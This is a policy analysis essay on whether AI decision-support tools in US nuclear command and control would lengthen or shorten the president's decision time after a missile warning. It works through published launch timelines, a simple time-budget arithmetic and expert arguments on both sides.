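# AI decision support in nuclear command and control: decision time, explainability and contractors' duties

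## How a nuclear warning becomes a decision, and where AI could enter

Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of a leader's authority over nuclear weapons through planning for their use, watching for threats, deciding what to do and passing orders to the forces. In the United States that authority rests with the president, who does not need the agreement of military leaders or Congress to order a launch, according to the Congressional Research Service. A president who hears that missiles are on their way may have only minutes to decide. Military planners hope that artificial intelligence (AI) will leave more of that time for thought by detecting, sorting and summarising information faster than people can. Critics expect the same tools to speed up everything else as well, leaving less time for thought. It is hard to judge either claim without knowing the steps from warning to decision,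 which are older than any current AI system, and how long each one takes.

### Authority and machinery

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) distinguishes NC2 from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), though writers often treat the two as one. Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, follows US doctrine, in which NC2 is the president's authority and its exercise, and NC3 is the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people used to exercise it.

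The doctrine divides NC2 into five functions. Force management covers assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying the forces. Planning means writing and revising plans for using the weapons. Situation monitoring means collecting and assessing information about forces, possible targets and events around the world. Decision-making covers assessment, review and consultation when leaders consider using a weapon. Force direction puts the decision into effect, which can mean carrying out a strike, stopping one or disabling weapons. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) assigns the same five functions to NC3, but the difference in label matters little.

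The command and control system is large and old. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and a projected cost of $154 billion to sustain and modernise them between 2025 and 2034. The whole system must meet what Cortino and Murphy describe as the "always/never" requirement. The forces must always be able to carry out a president's order, in any conditions, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order. These two demands conflict because each extra check against a mistaken launch takes time that a prompt launch needs.

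### From launch to order

The most detailed public timetable is in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), which reconstructs minute by minute what would follow a Russian missile launch. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of U.S. nuclear posture, estimated the figures himself, and the government publishes nothing comparable to check them against.

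About one minute after launch, US infrared satellites detect the hot plume of the rocket, which burns for four to seven minutes. Their data go at once to several command centres, including those of NORAD (the joint US-Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America) and Strategic Command (STRATCOM, which runs US nuclear forces), and the Pentagon war room. By minute four, the warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that North America is under threat. If confidence is medium or high, staff spend about the next five minutes getting the president and whichever advisers they can reach onto a secure call.

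At minute nine or ten, the STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat, the possible responses and their consequences, and recommends a response. The briefing takes about a minute. In an earlier interview, BloombergQuint's *Trump and the Nuclear Football* (2017), Blair said it takes no more than half a minute when an attack seems to be under way. Other advisers may be on the line, but they stay silent unless the president asks for their views. In exercises and real events, some have failed to join in time.

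Between minutes ten and fifteen, ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight. The warning teams then confirm the attack, and computers update their predictions of where the warheads will land. Radar matters because of a rule called "dual phenomenology", under which an attack assessment should draw on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. The rule is meant to keep a single fault or odd natural event from producing a false warning in both.

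Sources disagree about when this rule applies. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* that the US system raises an alert only after two different sensor systems have detected the threat. In Blair's timetable, the president is already on the call before the radars have detected anything, and Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, allows that satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president. These accounts are compatible if satellite data are enough to start the call but the final assessment waits for radar. That is a guess, but it matters because it affects how much of the president's time is spent with confirmed information.

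The president then deliberates until about minute seventeen, by Blair's estimate. A military aide who is always nearby carries the "football", a satchel that reportedly contains a book of prepared war plans. The president can choose one of these or, if time allows, ask STRATCOM for a different option. To give the order, the president tells the Pentagon war room which option to execute and proves his or her identity with codes from a card, the "biscuit". The war room finishes formatting and sending the launch order, a message half the length of a tweet, between minutes eighteen and twenty. Missile crews spend two more minutes authenticating it, setting targets and unlocking the weapons. The land-based intercontinental missiles (ICBMs) leave their silos between minutes twenty-two and twenty-seven, and the first Russian warheads land between minutes twenty-seven and thirty.

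In the scenario's timetable, US submarines do not begin to launch until minute 35 to 40, after the first warheads have landed. The time pressure therefore comes from the silo-based missiles.

The flight time of a missile from Russia is usually put at thirty minutes, and the Congressional Research Service gives fifteen minutes for one launched from a submarine near the US coast. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* gives the same two figures. Hays is more pessimistic, estimating fifteen to thirty minutes of warning for intercontinental attacks and "only minutes" for regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic weapons. Blair thought that stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines would probably reach their targets undetected, leaving no warning time at all.

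The time needed at the end of the chain is just as uncertain. Blair allows ten minutes from the president's order to the last ICBM leaving its silo. A declassified 1975 RAND report, published by the National Security Archive (2019), gave about seven minutes from the decision until the missiles reached high altitude. War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, cites planners who worked with a launch sequence of at least five minutes. These figures do not all measure the same interval, which may explain some of the gap between them.

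### The arithmetic of decision time

What remains for the president follows from simple accounting:

decision time = flight time − (detection + assessment + briefing + orders and launch)

Take round figures, chosen only for illustration. A missile flies for 30 minutes. Detection takes 2, assessment 4, briefing 8 (including the time it takes to get everyone on the line), and orders and launch 10. Then

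30 − (2 + 4 + 8 + 10) = 6 minutes.

Blair's timetable gives nearly the same result if the clock stops at the earliest impact, minute 27. Detection takes 1 minute, assessment 3, the calls and briefing 6, and orders and launch 10, which leaves 7 minutes. The same arithmetic shows why submarines off the coast worry people so much. If the 30 minutes in the illustrative version become 15, the result is minus 9. Staff would then have to shorten or skip some steps, or the president would have to give up on launching the ICBMs before the warheads arrived.

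Published estimates of the time the president would have to decide range from about two minutes to twelve. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two to three minutes "at best". Blair said in 2017 that it might be no more than six. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts put it below ten, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nuclear-risk non-profit, quotes a figure of at most twelve. All four are upper limits, and the highest is at least four times the lowest. Nobody has measured the actual time, which would vary with the attack, the president and how quickly someone could reach the president.

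The estimates probably differ partly because people count different things as time to decide. In Blair's timetable, radar reports arrive between minutes ten and fifteen, and the president must choose by minute seventeen. A president who waited for radar confirmation before seriously considering a response would have two to seven minutes. The lower end is close to Lewis's figure.

The identity assumes that the steps happen one after another. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) reject this in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required and the Institute for Defense Analyses carried out. They argue that leaders go back and forth between working out what is happening and working out what to do about it, and that an order to launch is one of several possible outcomes. They are right that the steps overlap, since the radars in Blair's own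 timetable report while the president deliberates. The identity still holds if each minute is counted only once, but it doesn't measure how well the time can be used. Six minutes with a clear picture and a trusted adviser on the line are worth more than ten without them. Chambers and colleagues likewise call relief from time pressure a means to better decisions, not an end in itself.

If AI software cuts a minute from detection, assessment, briefing or orders, the president gains a full minute to decide, provided that no other term in the identity grows and the flight time does not shrink. That is a large gain when the president has six minutes to start with. Much of the argument between optimists and critics is about whether those conditions hold.

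### When the clock binds

All of this assumes that the president wants to act before the warheads land. Launching a retaliatory strike after sensors report an attack but before it arrives is called "launch on warning". Official American sources often call it "launch under attack", but the terms are not used consistently. Hays uses "launch on tactical warning" for a strike ordered once an attack is confirmed, "launch under attack" for one ordered after the first detonations, and "ride out" for waiting until the attack is over. Chambers and colleagues found the vocabulary so loaded that they made up their own phrase, "employ before destruction".

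A 1968 history at the National Security Archive from Strategic Air Command, then in charge of US bombers and ICBMs, suggests that launching on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at the silos. The option entered the formal war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan and has stayed available ever since. The Council on Foreign Relations reports the point defenders of the posture always make, that a president is not obliged to launch on warning. Chambers and colleagues add that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on it.

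Chambers and colleagues also explain why the pressure falls on silo-based ICBMs. A president faces a use-it-or-lose-it choice only over weapons that an enemy can target and that crews can fire in time but cannot move out of the way. Submarines on patrol are hidden and bombers can take off, given enough warning, but silos cannot move. Losing a few ICBMs would still leave hundreds more, so the pressure becomes severe only if an enemy launches a massive strike that looks likely to succeed, or if the president fears that the attack will destroy the command system and perhaps kill the president. Chambers and colleagues call this the least likely but most consequential of the situations they examined.

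They think it more likely that an enemy uses a nuclear weapon in a regional war and the United States has to decide how to respond. The pressure then comes over hours or a few days, from discouraged allies, worsening battlefield conditions and the chance of a second strike. Shanahan speaks of days or weeks in some scenarios. The identity is of little use in such crises because flight time no longer limits decision time.

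Analysts disagree about how reassuring this is. Chambers and colleagues, who drew heavily on interviews with current and former officials, recommended keeping the prompt option. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2019) argues that time pressure creates two unacceptable risks, failing to respond to a real attack and launching a nuclear response to a false warning, and proposes giving the president a delayed option. Neither side denies that a president is allowed to wait, but they disagree about whether one would, on a call meant to enable a quick decision, with the STRATCOM commander recommending a response and the time to impact running down. No study can settle this, because no president has yet been in that position.

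### Four kinds of AI, and where each sits

"AI" in this debate means at least four kinds of software, which differ in how they produce an output and how close they now are to the warning chain.

The oldest programs follow rules written by engineers. The same input always gives the same output, so a reviewer can in principle trace any result back to the rule behind it. According to Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, early-warning systems already use such programs to identify a missile launch and its trajectory and pass the result to human operators for validation. Saltini and colleagues find automation at nearly every later stage. Algorithms in the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system, which combines warning data, characterise possible threats. Other software tracks the readiness of the forces, presents options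 and their consequences to leaders, and composes the launch message once a human has decided. If fixed rules count as AI, NC3 has used AI for decades.

A machine learning program, by contrast, derives a statistical pattern from examples instead of following rules written by engineers, and applies that pattern to new data. It can find patterns that nobody thought to specify, but it can also fail on cases unlike its examples, and the reasons for a given output are harder to recover. The clearest public case near the warning chain is Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that, as Mishra and Reiner describe it, combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture and lets operators assess threats faster. They leave open whether its output enters the formal attack assessment. Analysts also use learned image recognition to track mobile launchers in satellite pictures,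 which is more relevant in the days before a launch than in the minutes after it. The larger ambition is for learned models to combine data from the warning sensors themselves, tell warheads from decoys and reduce false alarms. Hays treats this as a prospect for future systems, and Saltini and colleagues infer it from official priorities.

Large language models are machine-learning systems trained on large amounts of text, which they can summarise, translate and generate. In the warning chain, their obvious use would be in the briefing, where someone has to turn many reports into a few sentences. No public source shows one being used there. The publicly known work is further from the warning chain. US agencies are piloting such models, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which build them, have worked with the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons establishment on research and risk evaluation. In September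 2025, Shanahan judged that current models were too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions, and he wanted officials to disclose any use of them in such work.

An agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, often with a language model choosing the steps. Unlike a summariser, which only produces text, an agent might query databases, redirect a sensor or run a planning tool, then act on the results. Mishra and Reiner expect teams of agents to generate and compare courses of action in seconds, a step that would fall between the assessment and the president's choice. This remains a forecast for nuclear decisions, although Shanahan thinks it highly likely that agents will enter military operations and intelligence analysis.

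Analysts disagree about whether newer AI is already inside NC3. Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state even intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. But his own article quotes the head of STRATCOM telling the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate" decision-making, which looks much like intent. Two months earlier, Saltini and colleagues thought it highly likely that integration was under way. The evidence for this is also thin, because it relies on the laboratory partnerships, which concern research, and on readings of official documents. In one case, Saltini and colleagues predict AI in a naval data link whose manufacturer does not mention AI.

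Shanahan's other worry, that AI will influence nuclear decisions from outside the nuclear system, is better supported. The warning procedure shows one way this could happen. Chambers and colleagues describe how, when data suggest an attack, human analysts judge whether the data are accurate partly by looking at the international situation. A missile report that would look like a fault in a quiet week could look like an attack after a month of mobilisation. If a language model had written the intelligence summaries the analysts read that month, its work would affect their assessment in the first four minutes, even if the warning system itself contained no language model.

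## The case that AI would give leaders more time

A missile's flight time is more or less fixed, so the longer staff take to work out what is happening, the less time the president has to decide. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official and congressional staffer, based her case for AI on this point in a January 2025 debate at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the transcript, CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), she puts the flight of an ICBM at 25 to 30 minutes, "with very little flex". She argued that computers should classify the objects and work out their flight paths, so that the person deciding has longer to consider the consequences of striking back. She would use AI almost everywhere in NC3, but would not let it release nuclear weapons without human supervision.

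In the terms of the decision-time identity, Mineiro expects software to shrink one or more of the four steps that eat into the flight time. Suppose it cuts assessment in the earlier example from four minutes to two, and everything else stays as it was:

30 − (2 + 2 + 8 + 10) = 8 minutes.

The president would have eight minutes instead of six, a third more. If Lewis is right that the president really has only two or three minutes, saving the same two minutes would nearly double that time.

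Even fairly simple software could give leaders more time, because some of the delay comes from clerical work. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, a report on the debate, describes military operations centres where staff officers still type in information by hand or read it out over secure phones, and adds that NC3 systems used floppy disks until 2019.

### What the commanders have promised

General Anthony Cotton, who led STRATCOM until late 2025, was the most prominent advocate of this argument. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes his October 2024 speech to a defence intelligence conference, in which he said the command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" for "complex, time-sensitive scenarios". He said the tools would process large amounts of data and allow "better informed and more timely decisions", but would never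 make the decisions. A month later he complained of terabytes of data that "would otherwise hit the floor" because nobody could process them.

In his written testimony to the Senate in March 2025, *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton*, Cotton (2025) is more careful than in these speeches. He divides NC3 into Detect, Decide and Direct. Detect covers the radars, satellites and intelligence sources used for warning and attack assessment. Decide covers the systems that should give the president, advisers and commanders "sufficient time to consider options". Direct covers the links that carry the decision to the forces. The division fits the identity well, with detection and assessment under Detect, the calls and briefing under Decide, and orders under Direct.

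In March 2025 Cotton, the head of STRATCOM, promised to "expand Presidential decision space", but he credited this to the modernisation programme as a whole, which includes new missile-warning equipment and better conference links. AI came up later, in a passage mostly about protecting the networks from intruders. There he made the promise Shanahan quoted, to "enable and accelerate" decision-making, and wrote that the command needs more data scientists and that opportunities exist to "bridge the gap" towards putting AI into the nuclear systems. He did not quite say that AI would provide the extra time. Faster decision-making would give the president longer to decide only if the time were saved in the steps before the president's choice.

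Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has kept AI on the agenda. Salem's *STRATCOM*, a trade-press account of the command's Deterrence Symposium in August 2026, reports that Correll listed integrating AI and autonomous systems among the tasks of a "once-in-every-other-generation" modernisation. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that he named machine learning and AI as one of three trends changing the strategic environment, along with information warfare and precision strike. He also warned that other states were investing in deepfakes and AI-assisted influence campaigns to narrow political leaders' choices. He was pointing out that an adversary can use similar technology to shrink the presidential decision space that Cotton had talked about widening.

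Air Force and Space Force officers made the most specific proposals at the Air & Space Forces Association's 2025 Warfare Symposium, which TWZ attended. Major General Ty Neuman, the planning chief of the Air Force command that runs the bombers and ICBMs, called speed "probably the most critical thing" that AI offered the next generation of NC3. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara said the president would always make the decision to use a nuclear weapon. None of these officers said how many minutes they expected to save, so each proposal has to be judged by how it would change the timetable.

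### Seeing the attack sooner

Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control at the National Security Council, asks in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* whether AI could detect an incoming attack more quickly and give a president more time to make a prudent decision. (He was speaking for himself, not for Sandia, the nuclear weapons laboratory where he now works.) The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* lists extra time for decision-makers as one stabilising effect AI could have by processing large volumes of satellite and radar data.

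Faster detection reduces the smallest term in the identity, so even instant detection would return only a minute or two.

AI is more likely to give leaders extra time against weapons that today's sensors might miss. If a sensor has recorded one of the stealthy cruise missiles that worried Blair, software that picks its faint track out of the background could give leaders several minutes of warning instead of none.

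AI could also help before a launch. Cotton told the Senate that North Korea's growing use of solid-fuel missiles lets it launch with much less warning than before, because crews do not have to fuel them on the launch pad. Software that detects other preparations, such as launchers leaving their garrisons, might help analysts recover some of that lost warning. The identity excludes this gain because it counts time only from launch, but a president who already expected trouble would be better prepared when the call began.

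### Merging the data and discarding false tracks

Most advocates expect AI to save time during assessment. Before the warning teams can report how confident they are, they have to establish whether readings from different sensors belong to the same object, whether that object is a missile and where it is going. Software could match the readings first and give the teams one track instead of several. Vaddi thinks a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems) might do this kind of merging much faster than people and "maybe more accurately". He adds that saving even a few minutes would matter a lot.

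AI may already be saving some of this time. Mineiro told the CSIS audience that the certified systems for warning and attack assessment use AI now. If she is right, and if she means more than the fixed-rule programs used there for decades, there is less time left to gain.

The radars also limit the benefit of faster merging. They detect the missiles between minutes 10 and 15, and software can't speed this up because the warheads must first rise above the radars' horizon. In the example, the president's six minutes run from minute 14 to minute 20. Cutting assessment by two minutes moves the start to minute 12. If the radars report at minute 10, the president has a confirmed warning for both extra minutes. If they report at minute 15, the president has five minutes with confirmation, with or without the software, and the two extra minutes come before it. The president could still use them to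 ask questions and go through the options, but they are less valuable than the increase from six minutes to eight suggests.

Discarding false tracks shortens the same part of the timeline. A track is the computer's record of one moving object, built up from successive sensor readings, and a false track is a record that matches no real missile. During a real attack, each false track the software removes leaves operators one fewer to check. When there is no attack, the benefit is different and probably greater, because a false track discarded at the operator's desk never leads to a call to the president.

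*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes an attempt to build such a filter. In 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. The paper also describes how software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of past launches, or monitor the sensors for odd patterns that suggest a fault. Technical failures caused several past nuclear false alarms, which supports monitoring the sensors.

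Neither Northrop nor the Space Force appears to have said publicly whether operators now use Northrop's software, what share of false tracks it removes or how much time it saves. Agahi, writing in November 2026, still describes the software as it stood in 2024 and says only that it could help operators "if successful".

The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, has published requirements for a newer project but no results. Its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026) invited companies to submit proposals by 24 September 2026 for AI tools that would combine scattered sensor data into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. The unit says existing tools struggle to tell closely spaced objects apart, follow emerging threats and keep their models of those threats current. It wants one system to take in live video, satellite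 images, radar feeds, maps and classified intelligence reports, and to attach a confidence score and a record of sources to its output. Some of that output would be displayed to people, and some would go directly to other machines to drive automated command-and-control workflows.

The unit also requires new data to reach the display within five seconds of arriving, and preferably within two. That limit covers only the machine's processing, whereas the four-minute assessment includes people looking at the result, doubting it, phoning another command centre and agreeing on what to report. If those human steps take most of the four minutes, a faster display will save little time. The call does not give the existing tools' delay either, so outsiders cannot work out how much processing time would be saved. InternetUA's *Пентагон хоче ШІ для ППО, який аналізуватиме ракети й дрони* (2026), a Ukrainian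 summary of the American coverage, reports that bidders must show they clearly beat current systems on both speed and accuracy. The results of those demonstrations, if published, would show the processing time saved.

It is also unclear whether the project is meant for nuclear warning. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, presents it as a way to reduce confusion in missile defence, where crews must quickly decide whether to fire an interceptor. Agahi treats it as relevant to nuclear early warning, which is reasonable because many of the same satellites and radars serve both purposes. But a tool that works well for an interceptor crew, who may have to act on a probable threat, would need further proof before its output went into a briefing for the president.

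Even perfect warning software could save only the six minutes that detection and assessment take. The other 18 of the 24 minutes that the example subtracts go to the briefing and to orders and launch. Saving all six minutes would give the president twelve minutes instead of six in an attack by ICBMs from Russia, which would be a very large improvement. For a missile from a submarine near the coast, the result would rise from minus nine minutes to minus three, so the steps would still not fit in the time available.

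### Preparing the options

In November 2024, again at CSIS, Cotton imagined a president telling him what he wanted done, according to TWZ. As things stood, Cotton would have had to promise an answer in "a couple of hours", but he would much rather have returned with options in a couple of minutes. He wanted help with processing intelligence and tracking the state of his own forces, where AI could "really shave a lot of time off". He was not asking for a machine that recommends war, and said that STRATCOM would never have a WOPR, the computer that nearly starts one in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

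Producing options faster would affect the briefing term, but it would hardly change Blair's timetable, because the plans in the football already exist and presenting them takes only about a minute. Most of the eight minutes in the example is spent getting people onto the line. The better conference links described in Cotton's testimony might shorten that wait, but they are communications equipment and don't require AI.

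AI would help when none of the prepared plans suits the situation. A president under attack can in theory ask STRATCOM for a new option, but if that takes two hours to prepare and the missile arrives in thirty minutes, the option comes too late. If AI cut the preparation to two minutes, the president could consider the new option, but would spend part of a very short deliberation waiting for it. In a regional war, the same tool would save hours that leaders could use. Cotton's example fits this slower kind of crisis much better than the thirty-minute one.

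Vaddi says that once a nuclear war is under way, the software might identify targets that matter less for the president's political objective or that earlier strikes have already destroyed. Planners also have to account for fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion disables the next. He doubts that people could track all this in real time while a president decides by the minute or by the hour, although he also asks whether such precision would matter much by then.

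A less dramatic way to save time is to do the work before the crisis. Mineiro's last argument in the debate was that AI can help staff to model, plan and run exercises, and she noted that the nuclear weapons establishment has long bought supercomputers for such modelling. If staff have written and rehearsed a plan in peacetime, they don't have to spend time on that during the countdown. They also have time to catch the software's mistakes, which makes this the easiest of the proposals to defend.

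### Getting the order through

Neuman proposes using AI at the end of the chain, to choose the fastest and most secure route for a message from the president to the forces. He told the symposium that signals in a future network will be "going in 100 different directions" and that a human operator will not be able to tell which paths are compromised.

This would reduce the term for orders and launch, but probably not by much. Crew preparations and the launches take up most of Blair's ten minutes. A better route would shorten only the time needed to send the message, which is already short on an undamaged network. The benefit could be far greater on a network under attack, where the route might determine whether the order arrives at all.

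Reliability may do more for decision time than speed does. A president might hurry partly for fear that the attack will cut the links to the surviving forces. A president who trusted those links to work afterwards could wait for the warheads to land, or for the warning to prove false. More reliable communications could therefore give a leader hours instead of seconds, without shortening any step in the identity.

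Other uses of AI serve the same purpose. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force told the symposium that AI could predict faults from maintenance records, so that crews can make repairs before a system fails. Cotton's testimony describes a pilot project, ordered by Congress and led by STRATCOM, to monitor NC3 networks for cyberattacks. Hays cautions that the move from analogue equipment to digital systems, which makes these uses possible, brings speed and resilience but also creates new vulnerabilities to attack.

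In the remarks that TWZ quotes, Neuman does not explain how the human in the loop would notice corrupted data. He insists on having a person make sure the data are right, because corrupted data would corrupt the AI's output. But he wants the AI because that person cannot tell which channels an enemy has compromised.

### Better information without extra minutes

Some supporters of AI do not base their case on saving time. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, quotes Shanahan's warning that the risks of greatly accelerating nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits, then argues for AI on other grounds. He wants the Pentagon to build models of how adversaries think, drawing on profiles of individual leaders, their likely objectives, the forces on each side and how much each side believes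 is at stake.

Peters illustrates this with a war between the United States and China in which American planners are considering a conventional strike on a naval base on Hainan island. In his example, which uses made-up numbers, the model might give a 68 percent chance that China responds with large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan, and a 20 percent chance that it does nothing. The chance of a nuclear strike might be 10 percent for the base in Guam and 2 percent for Hawaii. A commander who had thought of the strike as purely conventional would see a 12 percent risk of a nuclear reply and might choose another target. The commander would treat the model as one input among several, and people would still make the decision.

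The same reasoning can apply to a warning of attack. If better data show that only two missiles are coming, or that a faulty sensor caused the warning, the president has less reason to fear losing the silos and no longer has to act before impact, even though the warning time itself is unchanged. Vaddi similarly says that more information could help a president decide whether to attack at once or ride out the strike.

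Accurate information will not always calm leaders. If hundreds of warheads really are heading for the silos, a clearer picture removes the last reason for doubt and increases the pressure to launch. But no country has yet suffered a nuclear missile attack, so every warning of one has been false. An accurate system would have reassured leaders each time, and this is perhaps the best reason to want one even if it saves no time.

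Both versions of the argument depend on the information being better. Peters writes that if AI models can predict an adversary's behaviour better than people can, "it's irresponsible not to use them". Few would object if that condition were met. But he also describes nuclear strategy as anticipating responses to "largely unprecedented contingencies", and without precedents it is hard to find out whether a model's estimate of 12 percent is more accurate than an experienced officer's guess.

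## The case that AI would leave leaders less time

In the running example, software that halves the time for assessment gives the president eight minutes instead of six. Critics can accept that the software would work, but they doubt that the president would get the extra two minutes, or that the other times in the calculation would stay the same once the software was in use.

The clearest statement of this worry comes from a one-day workshop in Washington in February 2025, where thirty people from government, think tanks, universities and philanthropy discussed AI and NC3. The organisers' report, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), calls it "unintended decision time compression". Some participants saw value in giving leaders longer to decide. The concern was that AI analyses would encourage leaders to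 decide faster, which would speed up the conflict and leave them less time than before. The report gives no data for this and doesn't say how many participants agreed, so it should be treated as an informed guess.

That guess is fairly common. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes a chatbot-run search for works published since 2022. Excluding articles by or about the US military, most of the results took a negative view of AI in nuclear weapons systems because of fears about stability and escalation. However, a chatbot's survey of opinion is weak evidence of who is right, and the evidence is much stronger for some of the mechanisms behind the worry than for others.

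### Spending the saved minutes

The simplest way to lose the two minutes is to spend them on something else. In the running example, detection takes two minutes and assessment four, so the warning teams report at minute six. If software let them report at minute four, their commanders would have to decide what to do with the difference. They could start the call to the president sooner, as advocates intend. They could also keep the old deadline and have the teams check the software's answer, which might be wise but would leave the president with the same six minutes. Or they could add material to the briefing, since the software would now produce more to brief. If extra options and confidence figures stretched the briefing from eight minutes to ten, then

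30 − (2 + 2 + 10 + 10) = 6 minutes,

and the president would be back at the starting point.

The argument shows only that the time saved can disappear. Whether it would disappear depends on how organisations behave, and no nuclear state has published how long a warning procedure took before and after automating a step.

One nuclear precedent is mild evidence against this view. After the Cold War, Russia and the United States stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime. In *A Stable Nuclear Future*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) report that automation let either country put its missiles back on wartime targets in about ten seconds, and they have no doubt that this made leaders more comfortable with the change. Faster retargeting had therefore helped governments adopt a safety measure. The measure added little safety, since a ten-second delay would hardly hold up a mistaken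 order, and Russian missiles reportedly reverted to their American targets if crews launched them without a flight plan.

Staff could also lose time by forgetting how to work without the software. Participants at the FAS workshop worried that people's skills would decay as they came to rely on machines. Suppose the software fails during an attack, and a team that rarely does the job by hand now needs six minutes for an assessment that used to take four. The president then has

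30 − (2 + 6 + 8 + 10) = 4 minutes,

two fewer than before anyone bought the software. An enemy might arrange the failure. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2025), warns in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* that cyberattacks could put AI systems out of action at crucial moments and so delay a response.

### A ready answer

A president can also have eight minutes to decide and use only two of them. The president would then have more time available than before but would put less thought into the decision. This is the main concern in the FAS report. Exercises could test it by measuring how long leaders take between the end of the briefing and their order, with and without a machine's recommendation.

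SIPRI sorts military decision-support systems by whether they describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend an action. It argues that a recommendation may bias a leader towards acting if nobody can follow the reasoning behind it. Even a descriptive system can have this effect through its wording and layout. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, give an example in War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024). A program that detects missile fuelling could label its finding "fueling" or "preparing to launch". An analyst who reads the first label might look for more information, but the second is already a conclusion and might be wrong.

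Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that speed makes people more likely to rely on quick, intuitive judgement, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, instead of slower deliberation. A hurried leader would therefore be especially likely to accept the answer an AI system gives.

But the existing procedure already gives the president a ready answer, because the STRATCOM commander recommends a response in a briefing that lasts about a minute. AI would make matters worse only if its recommendation were harder to question than a general's. That is plausible, because a president can ask a general how sure he is and why. People have also deferred to automated systems in conventional war. In 2003, American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq. The crews had the final say on firing,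 but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar system. Horowitz and colleagues cite army investigators who found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot operators. Experiments in flight simulators have found similar deference.

The KGB's computer program VRYAN is a nuclear precedent. It tracked the balance of forces and was supposed to show Soviet leaders when they needed to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to send in reports that fitted the leaders' belief that the United States was seeking the ability to win with a first strike, and the program's assessments then strengthened that belief. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the leaders, many of them engineers by training, may have found numbers especially convincing. The Soviet leaders never ordered the strike, and while VRYAN is good evidence that a decision-support tool can increase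 leaders' fear over several years, it doesn't show that a tool makes them answer in two minutes instead of eight.

A quick answer can also be good. If the software correctly attributes a warning to a faulty sensor, the alarm can end six minutes sooner.

### A faster conventional war

The oldest version of the argument concerns wars that begin without nuclear weapons. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, predicted that algorithms would push combat to "machine speed", and some Chinese scholars have written of a "battlefield singularity", at which events move too fast for human decisions. Horowitz and colleagues add that if a country can lose a conventional war very fast, its leaders may have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons before they have had time to think about it, perhaps before they have noticed that they are losing. Leaders who feared for their regime or their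 nuclear command system might then escalate first.

All of this happens before any nuclear missile takes off, so the decision-time identity doesn't cover it, but similar subtraction works over a longer period. Suppose, only for illustration, that a regional war takes five days to reach the point where one side must decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, and that consulting allies and preparing options takes one of those days. Leaders have four days left to think and negotiate. If AI-assisted planning and targeting shortened the five days to two, and AI also cut the consultation and preparation from a day to an hour, leaders would have just under two days. They would gain 23 hours from the faster preparation but lose 72 because the war moved faster. Since Chambers and colleagues think a regional crisis is more likely than a massive surprise attack, a loss on this scale would matter more than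 most of the minutes in Blair's timetable.

The fall from five days to two is the doubtful step. Software can choose targets faster, but ships, fuel and soldiers move no faster than before, and the slowest of them often sets the pace of a campaign. Horowitz and colleagues also describe an opposite effect, in which automated processing of sensor data might give leaders a nearly live picture of the enemy's forces and reassure them that no surprise attack is coming.

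AI is already used in conventional war. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, a review of their 2024 article, Scharre and Depp (2026) write that putting AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, apart from work such as NC3 cybersecurity. The department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and has used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its recent operations in Iran. In their 2024 article, Scharre and Depp described both benefits and dangers of nuclear AI but didn't argue that AI would shorten decision time. The order of adoption they now describe could still do so, because leaders could face faster wars years before they have faster warning tools.

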